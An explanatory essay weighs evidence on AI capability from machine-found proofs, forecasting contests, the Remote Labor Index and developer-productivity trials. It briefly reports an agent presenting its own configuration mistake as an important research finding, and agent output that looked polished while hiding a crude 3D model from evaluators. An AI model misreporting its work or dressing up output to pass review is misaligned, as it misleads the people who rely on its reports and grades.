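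Anthropic published a proof on 2 December 2026 that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes the five-page paper, which is signed by Claude and constructs an operator on ℓ² with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. The operator is the limit of a sequence of simpler ones, built from "nilpotent" operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. A nilpotent operator turns every vector into zero if applied enough times.

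A model that relied on remembered answers could easily have got this wrong, because the answers in circulation were the opposite of the correct one. In 2013, Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that an invariant subspace always exists, then withdrew it after a gap was found. Two preprints from 2023, by Per Enflo and Charles Neville, make the same claim.

Claude did have help. While working on the proof, it read a construction that OpenAI had published in October for an easier problem about "hyperinvariant" subspaces. These must be invariant under every operator that commutes with the original operator, T, meaning that it gives the same result whether it acts before or after T. An operator can lack hyperinvariant subspaces and still have ordinary invariant ones.

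OpenAI's construction guarantees ordinary invariant subspaces. It separates the blocks of the operator T with projections that commute with T. If P is such a projection, then T(Px) = P(Tx) for every vector x, so T maps the range of P into itself, and that range is an invariant subspace. OpenAI's method therefore could not have solved the harder problem unaltered. Claude instead linked copies of the same block with small perturbations.

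An internal research model found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the presentation. Two outside proof checkers accepted the main theorems in Lean. Anthropic published a list of differences between the Lean version and the paper. For example, the Lean version obtains the operator through a weaker kind of limit, and one estimate has an extra factor of two.

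These differences affect how the result was reached, so a reader still needs to know whether the final theorem is the right one. If the theorem were about Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces, the result would be old, since Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples there in the 1980s. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) confirms that the Lean statement is about Hilbert spaces. The little-known site rebuilt the proof separately and ran it through three checkers. It also removed the word "closed" from the theorem, which makes the theorem false, and the proof failed, as it should.

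### Attempts that nobody hears about

Companies choose which results to announce, so a list of solved problems doesn't show how often models fail. This selective reporting matters less for proofs than for test scores. If a company ran a weak model on a multiple-choice exam 1,000 times and published only the best score, lucky guesses would inflate that score. More attempts also make a model more likely to find a proof, but they don't make a false proof any more likely to pass a proof checker like Lean.

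OpenAI's announcement gives a partial count of the attempts. The company's agents tried all six open Millennium problems and a few others. They wrote about 300 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models produce), including about 130 billion to solve Navier–Stokes. The only other success in the announcement was the Euler proof. One in six isn't a fair success rate for the Millennium problems because the staff moved agents away from the other five once Navier–Stokes looked promising.

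The effort also differed greatly from a normal benchmark run, in which a model often gets one attempt. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars. The result shows what a large system can achieve on a problem its operators selected, but it provides little evidence of how reliably one copy of the model would solve the next problem.

A company could provide better evidence by publishing a list of open problems, with a budget for each, before its models attempt them, then reporting every outcome.

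### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests already work much like this. Competitors commit to their answers before the events happen, and the organisers score their failures as well as their successes. In a series run by Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best bots, which are AI systems set up to make forecasts. Wilson (2026) gives the results so far in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the bots did worse.

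| Season | Bot team's score per question | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The scores depend on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened. A 20-point gap is roughly the difference between giving the correct outcome 60% and 73%, and a 0.26-point gap is the difference between 60% and about 60.2%.

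An improvement this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Metaculus put the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap at 11.4 to 28.6 points. Wilson's p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap implies a standard error of about 3 points. The change of nearly 20 points is therefore more than three times the standard error of that change. But the latest result doesn't prove that the teams are equally good, since the true difference could be about 6 points in either direction.

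The gap could also have narrowed because the questions got easier, since everyone does well when the answer is obvious. Wilson's other results make this a poor explanation. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, so the questions could still separate good forecasters from worse ones.

Better search tools don't seem to explain much of the improvement either. In the spring contest, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model with different search set-ups, and any differences between their scores could have been due to chance. Metaculus didn't vary the rest of the software around the model, and that software may also have improved.

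Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and machines. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI system came third. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the company behind that system, had written in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He reversed that judgment in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, a bot was leading with 661 points, ahead of a person with 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

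A Cup ranking is weaker evidence than the team comparison. With many competitors, the winner is likely to have been lucky as well as skilled. Points also add up across questions, which favours competitors who answer nearly all of them, and bots can do that without tiring. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, which put it in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd when compared only with the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which was below the middle of that group.

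Stories of trading profits are even weaker evidence, because people whose bots lost money have less reason to tell anyone. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) recounts meeting a start-up founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on a prediction market, and believes the story.

### Which doubts survive

The mathematical results refute the strongest version of the weak-tests view, that AI systems only repeat answers from their training data. Leaked answers and bad marking can't explain the Navier–Stokes proof or the invariant subspace counterexample. The forecasting results extend this finding to questions about current events, although a bot could do fairly well by copying betting market odds.

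It is harder to dismiss Mitchell's more modest suspicion that a model may retrieve something close to a remembered answer. Claude adapted OpenAI's construction, and OpenAI's agents had access to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method. But human mathematicians also build on published methods, and in both cases experts had failed to find the missing step. The suspicion is now mainly about how original the models are, rather than whether they can reason.

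None of this shows that a particular benchmark score is accurate. The Navier–Stokes proof came from a model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which holds the top GPQA Diamond scores on Artificial Analysis's list. We can't tell from the proof how many of GPT-6 Astra's points came from familiar questions or from clues in the answer options.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about construct validity also still applies. A mathematical problem has an exact statement, and a program can check a finished proof, so agents can make millions of attempts without a person judging each one. Most professional work can't be checked this way. Forecasting is somewhat closer to professional work, because the evidence is incomplete and the outcome may not be known for months. But employees often have to work out what the question is, while forecasters are given a precisely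 worded question and a rule for settling it.

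## Paid work: the Remote Labor Index and productivity studies

Sceptics propose testing models on paid work, since few people earn a living by proving theorems or forecasting elections. If rising benchmark scores reflect general ability, the same models should be doing useful work that employers would otherwise pay people to do. Memorising leaked test answers would not enable a model to produce a floor plan that a client accepts.

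People who trust the scores reply that useful work can lag behind ability for years. Companies take time to approve a new tool and learn to use it. A model that usually does a job well may still fail often enough that someone has to check its work. Speeding up one part of a job also saves little time overall if the rest takes as long as before. If a programmer spends 30% of the week writing code and AI halves that time, the same week's work takes only 15% less time.

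*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) attributes part of the gap to the tests, because their makers favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the tests.

A model given a complete job should do well if slow companies are the only obstacle, and badly if the tests overstate what it can do.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on whole freelance projects that people had already completed. The researchers, mostly from CAIS and Scale AI, started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They dropped categories that require physical labour, take months to show results, or produce work that evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser. They hired 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work, for $41 each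 on average. After adding some projects from other sources and several rounds of review, they had 240 projects in 23 categories.

Each project consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the job, and the professional's finished work. In one, a client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of an existing engagement ring with a differently cut stone. In another, a tree-care company needs a 60-second animated advertisement to go with a recorded voiceover. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

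Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but an agent's design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

The Remote Labor Index paper reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems, because nearly all the work failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers also audited every success, which is better protection against inflated scores.

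The best agent at launch, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Those six were worth $1,720, just over 1% of the set's total value. GPT-5's automation rate was 1.7%. Evaluators found that 46% of the agents' work was of poor quality and 36% was incomplete, including videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

Slow adoption can't explain these results, because the agents received the jobs directly. Leading models at the time scored over 85% on GPQA Diamond and over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, so high scores on those tests didn't imply the ability to complete a typical freelance project. However, newer models generally did better when evaluators compared two agents' work, which means the agents had been improving at projects they still failed.

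### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Scores then rose quickly. Those for Opus 4.6 and the July models come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November scores come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Published | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
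| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (high effort) | 41.3% |

Some reports, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, says US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. Counting the 22 missing projects as failures would have lowered the score to 14.6%. The later figure was 15.8%.

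Part of the rise came from a better set-up. For the July tests, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this loop improved results, but its chart doesn't show any model under both the old and new set-ups, so the size of the gain is unclear. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both had the new set-up, though Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run.

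This problem affects the November comparison less if all three models had similar set-ups. With 240 projects, the gap between 41.3% and 21% is nearly five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The tie between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is also plausible, since Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October 2026 put them joint first on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Some of these scores come from more independent sources than others. The index's makers published the first ones, and Scale AI's evaluators judged the July work for CAIS. Anthropic published the November scores when it launched the model that scored highest. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page copies its results from the makers' leaderboards, so it isn't a separate check. Companies can also compare models at unequal settings. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*,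 points out that on one coding test in the same launch, Fable 5.2 ran at a very high effort setting and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium.

Who judges the work matters even more. CAIS built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four older models matched that of human evaluators. The AI judge ranked the models well but passed far too many of the new models' projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. Fable 5.2's 41.3% is therefore comparable with the July scores only if people also judged its work. If an AI judge with the same bias produced that score, the human figure would be somewhere between 14% and 18%.

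### Gaming, cost and the ceiling

Mazeika and colleagues published ten of the 240 projects and keep the rest private. The early scores fit fractions of 240, so the public projects seem to count toward the score, but they can add at most about four percentage points. Direct leaks are therefore a poor explanation for the rise in scores.

A developer could still buy similar projects and train a model on them. At the price the researchers paid, 10,000 projects would cost about $410,000, which is very little for a leading AI company. The training would probably make the model better at such work, which would be real progress for clients with similar jobs. But the model's score on the index would then overstate how well it does other kinds of remote work.

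Agents' work can also mislead evaluators. One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Evaluators could detect this by opening the 3D file, but they have at most 20 minutes per project and may miss subtler faults. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to disagree more as agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

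Even a good professional is unlikely to get a perfect score, because evaluators could like a second freelancer's competent work less than the original. When maintainers reviewed human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. If second freelancers also passed 68% of the time, an agent that scored 41.3% would be about three-fifths of the way to the human level. Researchers could measure that level by paying freelancers to repeat a sample of the projects.

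The index could saturate soon if scores keep rising at this rate. That would show that agents can complete self-contained projects from a written brief. It would be weaker evidence about jobs that involve talking to clients or working in a team, which the index leaves out. The index also leaves out back-end programming, which may suit AI better than much of the work it includes, so the selection could bias scores upward or downward.

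Whether an agent is worth hiring depends on its cost as well as its success rate. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 limit on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professionals. Most attempts probably cost less than the limit, but the client would also have to work out which one in six was acceptable. At a success rate of 41.3% and the same limit, each accepted project would cost at most $363. A moderate rise in ability can therefore make an agent cheaper than a professional.

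The July results also limit what METR's time horizon can predict about paid work. Models fail more often on software tasks that take people longer, but on the Remote Labor Index their success rate didn't fall with human working time. They still couldn't do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, yet they took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

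### GDPval and Epoch AI's own jobs

Models did much better on OpenAI's GDPval, released a month before the Remote Labor Index. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote its tasks from their own work, and other experts compare a model's answer with a professional's without knowing which is which. Mazeika and colleagues describe models as close to matching humans on such tasks in 2025, when agents could complete only 2.5% of the Index's freelance projects.

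The two results are compatible, because GDPval tests single tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web search. A model can do several parts of a job as well as a professional and still fail to combine them into a finished product. Such a model is useful to a worker who does the rest, but it can't replace the worker.

GDPval has also been criticized for its choice of occupations. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object that it selects fields by their share of the economy, although AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and cybersecurity, and deliberately omits government and real estate. This selection may be sensible for comparing the best models, but the results are weak evidence of how AI performs in the average job.

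In a smaller test at Epoch AI, Hong and colleagues gave six models 11 tasks that its employees regularly do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but all of their work would have needed revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of replies too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the next generation also failed to meet the employee standard.

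Meeting most of a task's requirements is worth much less than meeting all of them. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 20 requirements would score 95% on average, but someone would have to correct its work on nearly two-thirds of tasks. Hong and colleagues think this explains part of the delay in AI's economic effects, and they expect those effects to grow as models meet all the requirements on more tasks.

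They had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that work. But if testers remove each task that models can do, it will always look as if AI can't yet do the job. The score can show progress only if it still counts the removed tasks.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

Most AI systems work alongside a person, so another way to measure their value is whether they save that person time. METR did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists for open-source projects they knew well, dividing large jobs into pieces of an hour or two. METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task. The trial used the tools available between February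 and June 2025.

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

This mistake is a reason to distrust other people's estimates too. For example, in Anthropic's launch material for Fable 5.2, an engineer at the software company Vercel says that projects that had taken weeks with other models took a few days with this one. Franzen notes that Anthropic selected the testimonials. The engineer may be right, but only a comparison with similar projects could confirm the claim.

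The slowdown is consistent with the benchmark scores, because a benchmark tests whether a model can finish a task alone, while the trial tested whether an expert saves time overall, counting the time spent writing instructions, waiting for the result and checking it. METR (2025) worried that people would take the slowdown as proof that AI tools weren't capable or useful, when its own research had recently found that models could complete tasks that take people one to two hours.

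Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes without AI, and trying AI first takes 20 minutes of writing instructions and checking the output. If the model succeeds 30% of the time and the developer otherwise starts again, the task takes 20 + 0.7 × 60 = 62 minutes on average. At a 50% success rate, it takes 50 minutes. The model can do some of the work in both cases, but it saves time only in the second.

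METR began a new experiment with more developers and newer tools in August 2025. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

These numbers have caused confusion because METR reported the first as a speedup of "-18%", meaning that the time fell by 18%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the original group's result as essentially unchanged, although the estimate had changed from a slowdown to a speedup. Others announced an 18% productivity gain. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) objects that METR considered the data too compromised to support that claim.

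The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. AI probably helped most on those tasks. Suppose AI halves the time needed for 40 out of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, saving 20% overall. If developers withhold 30 of those 40, the measured saving on the remaining 70 tasks is only 7%.

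METR thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The developers' reluctance is a sign that they value the tools, but it doesn't prove that the tools save time, since developers in the first trial also valued help that slowed them down. METR is changing the design and looking for other ways to measure the effect.

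Records of ordinary work avoid the problem of unwilling participants but lack a randomly chosen comparison group. *Vibe Coding* describes data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers continued to produce more with AI, but the time spent reviewing their changes, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than their output. Faster coding can therefore shift work to reviewers rather than reduce it.

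### Companies and the economy

Google DeepMind reported something similar about its own research in October 2026. It said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed. Both could be right, because the companies may use AI differently and the two claims use different measures. Neither provides evidence as clear as a trial would, since nobody can observe the same company over the same period without AI.

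Surveys of businesses show little change. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. That share would stay the same even if the companies that already benefited began to benefit ten times as much. Profits may also stay the same despite real improvements, for example if every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs and competition then forces prices down, so that customers gain instead.

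The economist Jason Furman wrote in November 2026 that the signs of productivity gains from AI were "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, but that increase comes from spending on AI, not from what AI produces. Burnham's evidence, the growing revenue of AI companies, is somewhat at odds with Furman's assessment. Customers may be paying for gains they expect later, or for help that saves employees time without yet increasing the company's output.

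### What the gap says about capability

A disappointing result is weaker evidence of a model's limited ability the more that result depends on other factors. Success on the Remote Labor Index also requires suitable software and a clear brief. In METR's trial, a developer also has to know when to use the model. A company's profits depend on managers, competitors and customers as well. The Index's 2.5% automation rate in 2025 was therefore much stronger evidence of limited ability than weak productivity figures are in 2026.

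The gap also can't show why a benchmark score was high. A model with excellent knowledge of chemistry and one that had memorised GPQA Diamond might both fail to run a laboratory. Their failure would show that the score was a poor measure of laboratory work, but not whether it came from knowledge or memorisation.

Because companies take time to adopt AI, rising productivity is also ambiguous evidence that AI is still improving. If developers stopped releasing new models tomorrow, companies would still spend years learning to use the existing ones, and productivity could rise throughout. A boom in 2028 could therefore result from abilities that models already had in 2026.

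Comparisons between models on the same paid work avoid much of this ambiguity. Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5, and companies' habits can't explain that difference. If the two models had equivalent set-ups and human evaluators judged their work by the same standard, most of the difference reflects a real gain in the ability to do such projects, whether or not businesses have used it yet.
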